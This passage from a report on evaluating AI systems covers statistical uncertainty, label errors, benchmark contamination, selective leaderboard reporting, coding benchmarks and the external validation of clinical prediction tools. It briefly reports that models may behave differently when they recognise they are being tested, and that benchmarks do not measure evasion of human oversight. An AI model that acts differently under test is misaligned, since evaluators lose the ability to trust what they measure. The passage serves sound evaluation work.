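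Developers can also raise a score by leaving out hard cases. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study on predicting autism that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. The reported accuracy may hold for clear cases, but a clinic can't tell in advance which patients those are. An exclusion does much less harm when users can apply it themselves before using the system. For example, a hospital can see that a lesion is on the sole of the foot and choose not to use DERM for it.

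Keeping only the hard cases can raise the share of wrong labels in a test. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied ImageNet, a collection of photographs long used to test image recognition. About 11% of the labels in its 50,000-image validation set are wrong. Guo ran 103 classifiers on these images and based the main analysis on 66 of them. Of the images that all 66 got wrong, 61% had wrong labels. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what a designer of hard tests wants. A test built from the failures of existing models may therefore measure how often a model agrees with incorrect labels.

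These failures are at least a good place to look for errors. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic language model, reviewed every test question that at least one strong model had answered incorrectly, and removed 5.3% of 69,168 questions. But this method finds only errors that count against a model. A question with a wrong answer key stays in the test if every model gives that same wrong answer, so scores on the cleaned test are probably a little too high.

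Automated searches can also miss consistent labeling mistakes, because a model trained on them learns to rate the wrong labels as likely. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used software that flags labels a trained model rates as unlikely, and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average in ten widely used test sets. Larson and Leach tried this kind of software on RVL-CDIP's test pages, and it found less than a quarter of the errors.

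### The interval for a proportion

Even a test set without any of these defects is only a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. If a system is right on a proportion p of n independent cases, the usual 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 90% accuracy on 500 cases, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 0.0134. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 87.4% to 92.6%. If testers drew many samples of 500 and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the system's true accuracy. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many cases.

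The n in the formula is the number of cases that the metric uses. Sensitivity uses only true cases, so a test on 1,000 lesions with a melanoma prevalence of 2.5% measures it on 25 melanomas. If the system catches 24 of them, its sensitivity is 96% and the formula gives an interval from 88% to 104%, even though sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. The formula works badly with few cases or with proportions near 0 or 1. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, gives about 80% to 99% here.

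Developers with little data often use cross-validation instead of a single test set. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train a model on four and test it on the fifth, repeat this until each part has been used for testing, and average the five scores. The scores are not independent, because the training sets overlap. When Roth computed 95% intervals from cross-validation scores in the usual way, the intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time.

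Many evaluators report no confidence intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that almost none of the tools for small AI evaluations quantify uncertainty, although proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals. NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its draft on automated tests of language models, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, has a section on analysing and reporting results.

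A second NIST document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), explains that an interval depends on whether the claim is about benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, or generalized accuracy, which is performance on a wider set of similar questions. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, its benchmark accuracy is known exactly, but its generalized accuracy remains uncertain because other questions might have been easier or harder. The formula above suits generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A company could then truthfully advertise a higher score on a science test without having shown that its model is better at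 science questions.

Keller and colleagues also estimate how difficult each question is, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. This can narrow the interval for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

### Clustered cases and paired comparisons

The formula also assumes that the results for different cases are independent. Suppose the 500 cases are photographs of 100 patients, five of each. If the system always gets all of a patient's photographs right or all of them wrong, the test has only 100 independent results, and the interval widens from ±2.6 to ±5.9 points. When results for the same patient are only partly correlated, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of photographs per patient and ρ is the correlation. With five photographs and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3 and the interval is ±4.6 points.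 Splitting the data by patient prevents leakage but doesn't remove this effect.

The effect can be large for language models too. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recomputed the standard error (the part of the formula after 1.96) for a reading test with several questions on each passage. Allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error, which made the test about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On another reading test, the standard error grew by 10%. Because the effect varies so much, testers have to calculate it from their own data.

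Comparing two systems on the same cases narrows the interval for the difference between them, because both tend to fail on the difficult cases. Suppose that system A gets 450 of 500 cases right and system B gets 435, a difference of 3 points. If we know only the two scores, the interval for the difference is ±4.0 points, so the systems could be equally good. Now suppose we also know that A alone was right on 25 cases and B alone on 10, while they were both right or both wrong on the other 465. The variance of the difference per case is then 35/500 − 0.03² = 0.0691, and the interval is 1.96 × √(0.0691/500), or ±2.3 points. A is better, by somewhere between 0.7 and 5.3 points.

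Miller recommends this paired analysis wherever it is practical. It requires both systems' results on each case, so a buyer can't do it from two brochures. Larson and Leach ask researchers who will not release a model to release at least its prediction for every test document, which would also let others rescore the model after correcting the labels.

### When a test finds no failures

For a system that never fails in testing, the formula gives an interval of 0% ± 0, as if the test had proved that failure was impossible. A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate could be without the clean result becoming too surprising. If the system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

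(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%, so the test hasn't ruled out a failure rate of around 1 in 100. A system that fails on average once in 200 uses would pass the same test 22% of the time.

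If hospitals use a program on 100,000 patients a year, a 1% failure rate means 1,000 failures. That may be tolerable if the failure is a misspelt name in a letter, but not if it is a tenfold overdose. To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1 in 10,000, testers need 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails. Showing that an automated car rarely kills anyone takes a long time for the same reason.

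Testers can find rare failures faster by concentrating on situations in which they expect the system to fail. This is a good way to discover that a dangerous failure exists, but it doesn't show how often the failure will happen in ordinary use. Estimating a failure rate also requires testers to be able to recognise failures. For example, if a program clears 300 patients and nobody checks them for cancer, those cases can't be counted as 300 trials without a failure.

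### Subgroups

A system can score well overall and still fail a small group. The figures below are invented and add up to the familiar 90% on 500 cases.

| Patients | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 450 | 90% | 87% to 93% |
| Lighter skin | 450 | 414 | 92% | 89% to 95% |
| Darker skin | 50 | 36 | 72% | 60% to 84% |
| Darker skin, over 70 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 42% to 98% |

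The system is clearly worse for patients with darker skin, but its error rate for them could be anywhere from one in six to two in five. The test shows almost nothing about its accuracy for the oldest patients, because there were only ten of them. Even if the system had been wrong about all ten, its overall accuracy would have been 88.6%, well within the original interval.

Measuring accuracy for darker skin as precisely as for the whole sample would take about 1,100 patients from that group. If the group makes up a tenth of all patients, a random sample would need about 11,000 people, so it is cheaper to deliberately recruit more patients from the group and weight the results when computing the overall figure. Sensitivity is even harder to measure precisely because, at a prevalence of 2.5%, 50 patients would include one melanoma, or perhaps none.

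Developers often use stratified sampling, which gives the test set the same proportions of, say, men and women as the full dataset. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that balancing several characteristics separately can misrepresent combinations of them. A test set may have the right share of women and the right share of black patients but hardly any black women. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the expected accuracy for relevant groups, and a regulator reading those figures needs to know how many cases each one is based on.

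Checking many groups creates false alarms. If a system works equally well for 20 separate groups and a tester applies a 5% significance test to each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to differ. A surprising gap in a small group is a good reason to collect more data from it before drawing a conclusion. Until then, the provider can't claim that the system works for that group.

### What the interval leaves out

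A confidence interval covers sampling error, which comes from chance in which cases end up in the test, but not leakage, wrong labels or a test population that differs from the users' own.

RVL-CDIP has 40,000 test pages, so a model that classifies 92% of them correctly has a confidence interval of about ±0.3 points. All the pages come from the tobacco industry and date from 2006 or earlier. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 documents of the same types from other sources, most of them newer. On these, accuracy fell by up to 28 points for models that used only the page image and by 3 or 4 points for models that used the text. The researchers included only unambiguous documents, so an ordinary office's files might well be harder. Adding another 40,000 tobacco pages to the test set would narrow the interval but would not make the score a better estimate of accuracy on today's documents.

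Generalized accuracy doesn't solve this, because it applies only to questions similar to those in the benchmark. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that work on AI testing, recommends calculating whether a test has enough items and making test conditions as close to actual use as is practical. It doesn't cover how to interpret results.

A buyer may therefore learn more from a small test on its own cases than from a large test elsewhere. If a hospital tests the software on 500 of its own patients, chosen at random, and establishes the correct diagnosis for each, the result applies to the patients it treats, with an uncertainty interval of a few percentage points. This holds at least while its patient population and the software stay the same.

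## Benchmark scores of general-purpose models and agents

A hospital can test skin cancer software on its own patients because the software does one job. General-purpose language models write computer code, answer questions about elections and change airline bookings, so no single population of cases can supply a test set. The companies that develop them publish benchmark scores instead. A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of tasks with a scoring rule. Readers tend to treat the score as a measure of a much broader ability, such as programming. This is justified only to the extent that the benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures what its makers say it measures.

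### How testers produce a score

Testers choose a version of the model and write its instructions, called the prompt. If the model is to work as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps on its own, they also give it tools, such as a command line for running programs. They set its effort, meaning how much computing it may use to reason before it answers. They also decide how many attempts it gets and who or what grades the results. Each of these choices can change the score reported under the same model name.

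Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, so a Mythos score on a test of hacking skills would describe a product that most customers can't get. Scores can also differ between minor versions of a model. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored about 76.3% and GPT-5 about 72.8%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

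Benchmark prompts differ in how fully they specify what the user wants. The prompt for one task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 states that the agent's program must run at least 5,000 times faster than an existing one, and lists the cases that the hidden tests cover. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses this prompt as an example of a task that leaves the agent nothing to infer about what the user wants. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, keeps the prompts in its own benchmark short for that reason. A model that follows detailed specifications well but guesses intentions poorly would look better on a test with detailed prompts.

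The software that connects a model to its tools, called a scaffold or harness, can also change. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research institute significantly upgraded its scaffold for the benchmark in February 2026 and runs only 484 of the 500 tasks. Its scores from before and after the upgrade therefore come from different set-ups, and none are fully comparable with scores on all 500 tasks.

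Tests of customer-service agents have another source of variation, because a second language model often plays the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment in which replacing one simulated customer with another changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points, more than the gap between many competing models.

Stanford HAI notes that independent testers have sometimes measured lower scores than developers published. Different test set-ups can produce such a gap without anybody cheating. But outsiders can check whether that is the cause only if both parties disclose how they ran the tests, and published evaluations often omit some of the details.

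### Publishing the best of several results

A developer usually has many variants of a model before release. Suppose that all of them would solve 70% of a benchmark's tasks in the long run, and that chance moves each measured score independently, with a standard deviation of two points. If the developer tests several variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be too high:

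| Variants tested | Average highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.1% |
| 5 | 72.3% |
| 10 | 73.1% |
| 100 | 75.0% |

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for choosing the highest of several scores. If ten variants all have a true score of 70%, the usual 95% interval around the highest score would lie entirely above 70% about 22% of the time, instead of 2.5% for a single variant. If the variants differ in quality, picking the highest scorer is a sensible way to find a good one, but its score still partly reflects luck. The developer can remove this effect by testing the chosen variant again on new tasks and publishing the second score.

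The best-known case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period covered. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest rating by about 100 points, which corresponds to winning 64% of votes against an otherwise equal model. In March 2026, fewer than 25 points separated the top four companies on the site.

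Luck in the voting can't easily account for 100 points. If each variant received 3,000 votes, chance would raise the score of the best of ten by only about 10 points, so most of a 100-point gain would have to come from voters preferring that variant. The ranking would still be misleading, because the company has selected for the taste of the site's visitors and its competitors haven't had the same opportunity. The researchers also entered private variants on the real site and concluded that submitting several can bring an advantage even when they are identical or nearly identical. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to climb the ranking, which Meta disputed.

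Selection can also be disclosed. Cognition runs each model at every available effort setting and reports the setting with the highest score. In the original version of its benchmark, it averaged five runs at each setting, which reduced the effect of luck. But a model with six settings still has more chances at a high score than a model with two, and a customer who keeps the default setting may see worse results than those reported.

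### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of a benchmark losing its value is in coding. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of "issues", or bug reports on the website GitHub, that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source software projects written in Python. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change. Hidden tests then check the result. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others should pass both before and after, to confirm that the change broke nothing else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

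Some of these tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500. It published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, and the score soon became a standard part of model announcements. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting it and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

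Some tests rejected correct answers. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentioned, so a model that fixed the problem under another name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the task hadn't asked for. One issue described a single bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

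If a model could pass those 82 tasks only by luck or inside knowledge, a model with neither could score at most 83.6% on the whole benchmark. The best published score was already 80.9%.

The other reason was contamination, a form of leakage in which a language model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or answers. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and many companies train on them. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over 15 rounds. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks word for word, or the original developer's fix. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did both for one task when given only its identification number. OpenAI first suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that were almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of these, GPT-5.2 referred in its reasoning to a feature that the hidden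 tests required and that came from a later release of the software.

OpenAI's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that higher scores "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark". The questioning shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this added. Overly strict tests also lower the score, while contamination raises it, so a buyer looking at 80.9% in early 2026 couldn't tell whether it was too high or too low.

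The audit would also have missed most tasks with overly lenient tests, because such tests let models pass and the audit looked at the 138 tasks that o3 struggled with.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and later withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final judgement, and this review found 200 broken, while a separate panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Models could hardly have reached 80.3% if every broken task had rejected good solutions, but some had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named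 such weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

### Changes that a maintainer would accept

The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to merge into the shared code, want code that passes the tests, that others can read, and that doesn't break something the tests overlook. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by five models, the newest from September 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change.

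METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that human developers had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these, so METR expressed every result as a percentage of that human baseline. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, and the models' scores fell by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

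Some rejections concerned style, but in others the change didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, so some of the tests were too lenient.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. With only 47 human changes, the baseline of 68% has a margin of about 13 points either way, which METR's intervals don't include. Adjusted for the baseline, the score of the model with 34% could therefore be anywhere from about 42% to 62%. The maintainers may have recognised some of the old human changes, and they couldn't run the automatic checks they normally use. They also ignored missing tests, which favoured the models. METR's main caveat is that each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would usually get comments and try again. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening over time, but this depended on which models it included.

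Cognition built FrontierCode to measure directly whether a change is good enough to merge (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed criteria for grading a change. A criterion is a "blocker" if the maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero; otherwise it gets a weighted score that also reflects qualities such as readability.

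Programs check most of the criteria that can be checked automatically. They run hidden tests, confirm that the change stays within the files it should touch, and confirm that the model's own tests fail on the old code, as they should. A language model judges style, and another adapts the hidden tests to the names a solution uses, so that a correct answer wouldn't fail a task like the one with "get_annotation".

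One FrontierCode task is to write a new function that prints warnings and use it in place of the old method throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of long warnings and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, but the change failed a blocker because later changes to the function would affect only the first line of those warnings. A maintainer would probably have caught this and asked for a correction that takes a minute. The change still scores zero, so FrontierCode, like METR's study, measures what a model delivers without feedback.

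Version 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Some criteria test thoroughness, such as whether a model that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it elsewhere. The table shows six of the eight models that Cognition compares across the two versions, each at its best effort setting.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Difference in points |
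|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The comparison predates Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The harder version widened the gaps between the models' scores and changed their ranking, with SWE-2 falling from third to sixth of the eight. A buyer who ranked models by the earlier version would have made a different shortlist.

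A score of 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the model's changes. A change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so at least 45.5% of the changes clear them, and probably more. Programs and language models apply the criteria, without a maintainer looking at each change. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human work they saw, but Lu and colleagues give no score for human developers, so the gap between 45.5% and what a competent programmer would achieve is unknown.

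Cognition keeps the tasks secret to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "flawed" and *FrontierCode 1.1* "not enough info".

### Whether a higher score means faster work

Employers mostly want to know whether a tool gets work done sooner. METR tested this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they meant to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%), so the benchmark scores were not a reliable guide to whether the tools would save these developers time.

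This result, which people still quote, describes tools from early 2025. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

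METR thinks the real gain was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest AI users did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks, and one developer avoided submitting work that AI could do in two hours but would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken. METR considers the new estimates very weak evidence of the size of the gain and is changing the design of the trial.

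Developers' own estimates are much larger. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI tools made them three times as fast (the median answer), but they put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about past gaps between what developers believed and what METR measured. I trust the direction of these answers more than their size.

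Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's capabilities index. The tasks are a narrow sample because they all come from one institute, but nobody had published them as a benchmark for developers to aim at.

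### One success or eight in a row

A score of 90% usually means that a model succeeded in 90% of single attempts. A company that uses an agent for the same job every day needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed every time. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If a person can check the results and keep the best, only one of the eight attempts needs to succeed, and the chance of that is nearly 100%.

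The average alone doesn't determine either figure, because some tasks are harder than others. All three models below would score 90% on a single attempt:

| Chance of success on each task | All eight attempts succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 43% | nearly 100% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 58% | nearly 100% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

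The last model is the easiest to work with because its users can learn which tasks not to give it. Testers must repeat each task to tell the three models apart.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, published in early 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. They divide reliability into consistency across runs, robustness to small changes in the task or its surroundings, predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad its failures are). They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. None of the models now at the top of the rankings existed at the time, so that finding may be out of date. The distinction still matters because two agents can both fail in 5% of cases, but one may fail by asking for help and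 the other by deleting a customer's booking.

Sushant Mehta's *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 paper on agents for businesses, gives an example in which the success rate is 60% for a single run but 25% when the agent must succeed on all eight runs. If the tasks were equally difficult and the attempts independent, the second figure would be less than 2%, so the agents must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

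The same paper (preprint 2511.14136) is the usual source for a widely repeated "37% gap" between agents' results in the laboratory and in deployment. Mehta tested six agents on 300 business tasks and had 15 experts assess the proposed scoring method, but neither exercise compared the same agents before and after deployment. The 37% is therefore not a measured gap, and subtracting it from a benchmark score is not a valid way to predict performance in use. Measuring the gap would require the same model and the same definition of success in both settings. METR's comparison of test results with maintainers' decisions comes closer to that than anything in Mehta's paper.

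### Metrics with misleading names

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for language models, based on a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The firm calculates the rate only from the questions that a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. A rate of 59% therefore does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are made up, though many readers would take it that way.

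Two invented models show how much this matters. Each answers 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 300 |
| Wrong | 118 | 280 |
| Declined to answer | 82 | 420 |
| "Hallucination rate" | 118 / 200 = 59% | 280 / 700 = 40% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 11.8% | 28.0% |

Model B has the lower hallucination rate but gives more than twice as many wrong answers. The rate can even rise when a model improves. If Model A learned the answers to 50 of the questions it used to decline, it would still give 118 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would rise to 118 / 150, or 79%.

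The metric is still useful because it measures what a model does when it lacks the answer. A name like "guessing rate when it doesn't know" would be clumsy but more accurate. A buyer should also ask for the share of correct answers, because the two figures together give the share of all questions the model gets wrong.

The name of a measure can also change when people retell a result, as happened with DERM. Stanford HAI writes that a review found invalid question rates of up to 42% in widely used benchmarks, with the highest rate in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its chart labels the figure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be invalid. On that reading, the review found 21 invalid questions among those 50, and 42% is not the rate for the whole test. Cognition advertises an "81% lower false positive rate" than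 SWE-bench Pro, but further down the same page it applies the 81% to all misclassification errors. A false positive here is a bad change that passes, so the broader claim would also cover good changes that fail.

### The tasks and the product behind the score

Even a consistent, accurately named score describes performance only on the benchmark's tasks, and those tasks may be flawed. Caban cites a review of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven of them. In one set of airline booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, probably because the right response to many requests was to leave the booking unchanged. The program that always answers "no melanoma" presents the same problem. A tester can avoid it by running a do-nothing agent first and reporting its score next to the others.

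Caban also proposes a formula for how such faults combine. If 70% of the useful signal survives the choice of tasks, 80% survives the simulated users and 75% survives the grading, then at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% is left. Caban calls this a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem. The formula deserves caution because nobody has measured the grading part for any of the benchmarks Caban examined, and because errors can offset one another, as strict tests and contamination did in SWE-bench Verified. Still, Caban is right that several modest faults can combine into a large one.

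Benchmarks can also leave out what regulators most want to know. One analysis that Caban cites compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the abilities that matter under the European AI Act. Nearly 93% of the relevant coverage concerned models' tendency to hallucinate and the reliability of their performance. None of the questions dealt with self-replication or evading human oversight.

The tested system may also differ from the one the public uses. Testers may reach a chatbot's model through an interface for software developers, while most people use the website or app, which can add instructions, web searches and warnings. A developer's own score may also come from an effort setting that few customers choose. A buyer should ask which product the testers used and when, since the company may have changed it afterwards.

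### Scores that are too low

Benchmarks can also understate what models can do, though most criticism assumes that they overstate it. OpenAI's audits found many tasks on which a correct solution would fail, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults that its maintainers rejected. In the experiment with simulated customers, agents did better with them than with real people on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on the hardest ones.

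A weak set-up can hide an ability altogether. A model without a command line can't run its code to find mistakes, and a model that gets one attempt can't respond to a reviewer. Users who supply a command line and let the model revise its work after review will see better results than the benchmark predicts. METR therefore presents its findings as a warning against reading scores naively and makes no claim about the limits of what agents can do.

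A score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high for a regulator who wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a power station, whereas a buyer would at worst miss an opportunity. OpenAI uses coding evaluations when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and warns that flawed tests can distort those decisions. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. A tester who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should therefore use the strongest tools, the highest effort and many attempts, even though the resulting score will overstate what an ordinary user gets. To predict ordinary use, a tester should instead copy the customer's set-up, including its defaults.

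## Why performance changes between testing and use

Epic, the maker of the sepsis model, also supplies hospitals with other prediction tools. It trains each tool on data from a few hospitals and then offers it to all its customers. Outside researchers have now tested these tools enough to show how well Epic's own performance figures hold at other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 of these outside studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The figures the review attributes to Epic come from documents that only Epic's customers can open.

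| Tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside studies | Lowest and highest outside result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Sepsis model, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

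The deterioration index, which warns that a patient may die or need intensive care, performed almost exactly as Epic had reported. So did a model that predicts deaths in intensive care (0.89 against 0.90), though only one outside study had tested it. The gap for readmissions was small, but the sepsis model and the end-of-life index fell well short of Epic's figures.

The last column matters more to a hospital than the average does. Patel and colleagues report that for each of the five tools, at least 93% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. That percentage is bound to be high when studies have tens of thousands of patients, because chance then has little effect, so the range better shows how large the differences are. The pooled figure for the sepsis model has a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, but five of the 11 results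 behind it fall outside that interval. The interval describes uncertainty about the average, so it is not the range a buyer can expect at a particular hospital.

The evidence on the sepsis model is also narrower than 11 results suggest. Nine come from a single hospital network. The other two come from the University of Michigan and cover overlapping years, so they probably count some of the same patients twice.

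### Different patients

The AUROC depends on which patients are in the test as well as on the software, because it averages over pairs of patients and some pairs are easier to rank than others. Suppose a sepsis model ranks a patient with sepsis above a seriously ill patient without it 75% of the time, and above one with only a sprained ankle every time. If everyone in the test is seriously ill, the AUROC is 0.75. If 60% of the patients without sepsis have only sprained ankles and the rest are seriously ill, it is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.90.

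Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. When the researchers scored individual predictions by where the patient was at the time, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The 0.89 is correct for all visits, but a hospital that relied on it when buying the model for intensive care would get worse performance than it expected.

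Case mix also explains part of the shortfall in Epic's end-of-life index, which estimates a patient's risk of dying. The index scored 0.82 among 215,731 people aged 65 or over, but 0.73 and 0.71 in two studies of cancer patients, who are harder to tell apart because most are gravely ill. The pooled 0.76 averages all three results, so it is a poor estimate for older people generally. Even the best of the three is well below Epic's 0.89.

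Some groups are so unlike the usual patients that a tool doesn't work for them. The readmission model scored 0.72 to 0.76 at three hospitals in the Duke University system. Among 467 Duke patients receiving antibiotic infusions outside hospital, it scored 0.51, about the same as guessing.

The first sepsis model similarly did worse, in general, where more patients had sepsis across the nine networked hospitals that tested it. Its AUROC was 0.72 at a hospital where 4.0% of patients had sepsis and 0.54 at one where 12.0% did, although it scored higher at a hospital with a prevalence of 8.2% (0.70) than at one with 6.5% (0.60). *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, University of Michigan IHPI's summary of the study, reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. Prevalence can't lower an AUROC by itself, so the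 likelier explanation is that hospitals with a lot of sepsis also have many other very ill patients, whose abnormal heart rates and blood tests resemble those of sepsis.

A new population doesn't always change the AUROC. At the University of Michigan, the deterioration index had an AUROC of 0.80 both for patients with COVID-19 and for other patients, although about 21% of the COVID-19 patients deteriorated, compared with 4% of the others.

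### A different definition of the outcome

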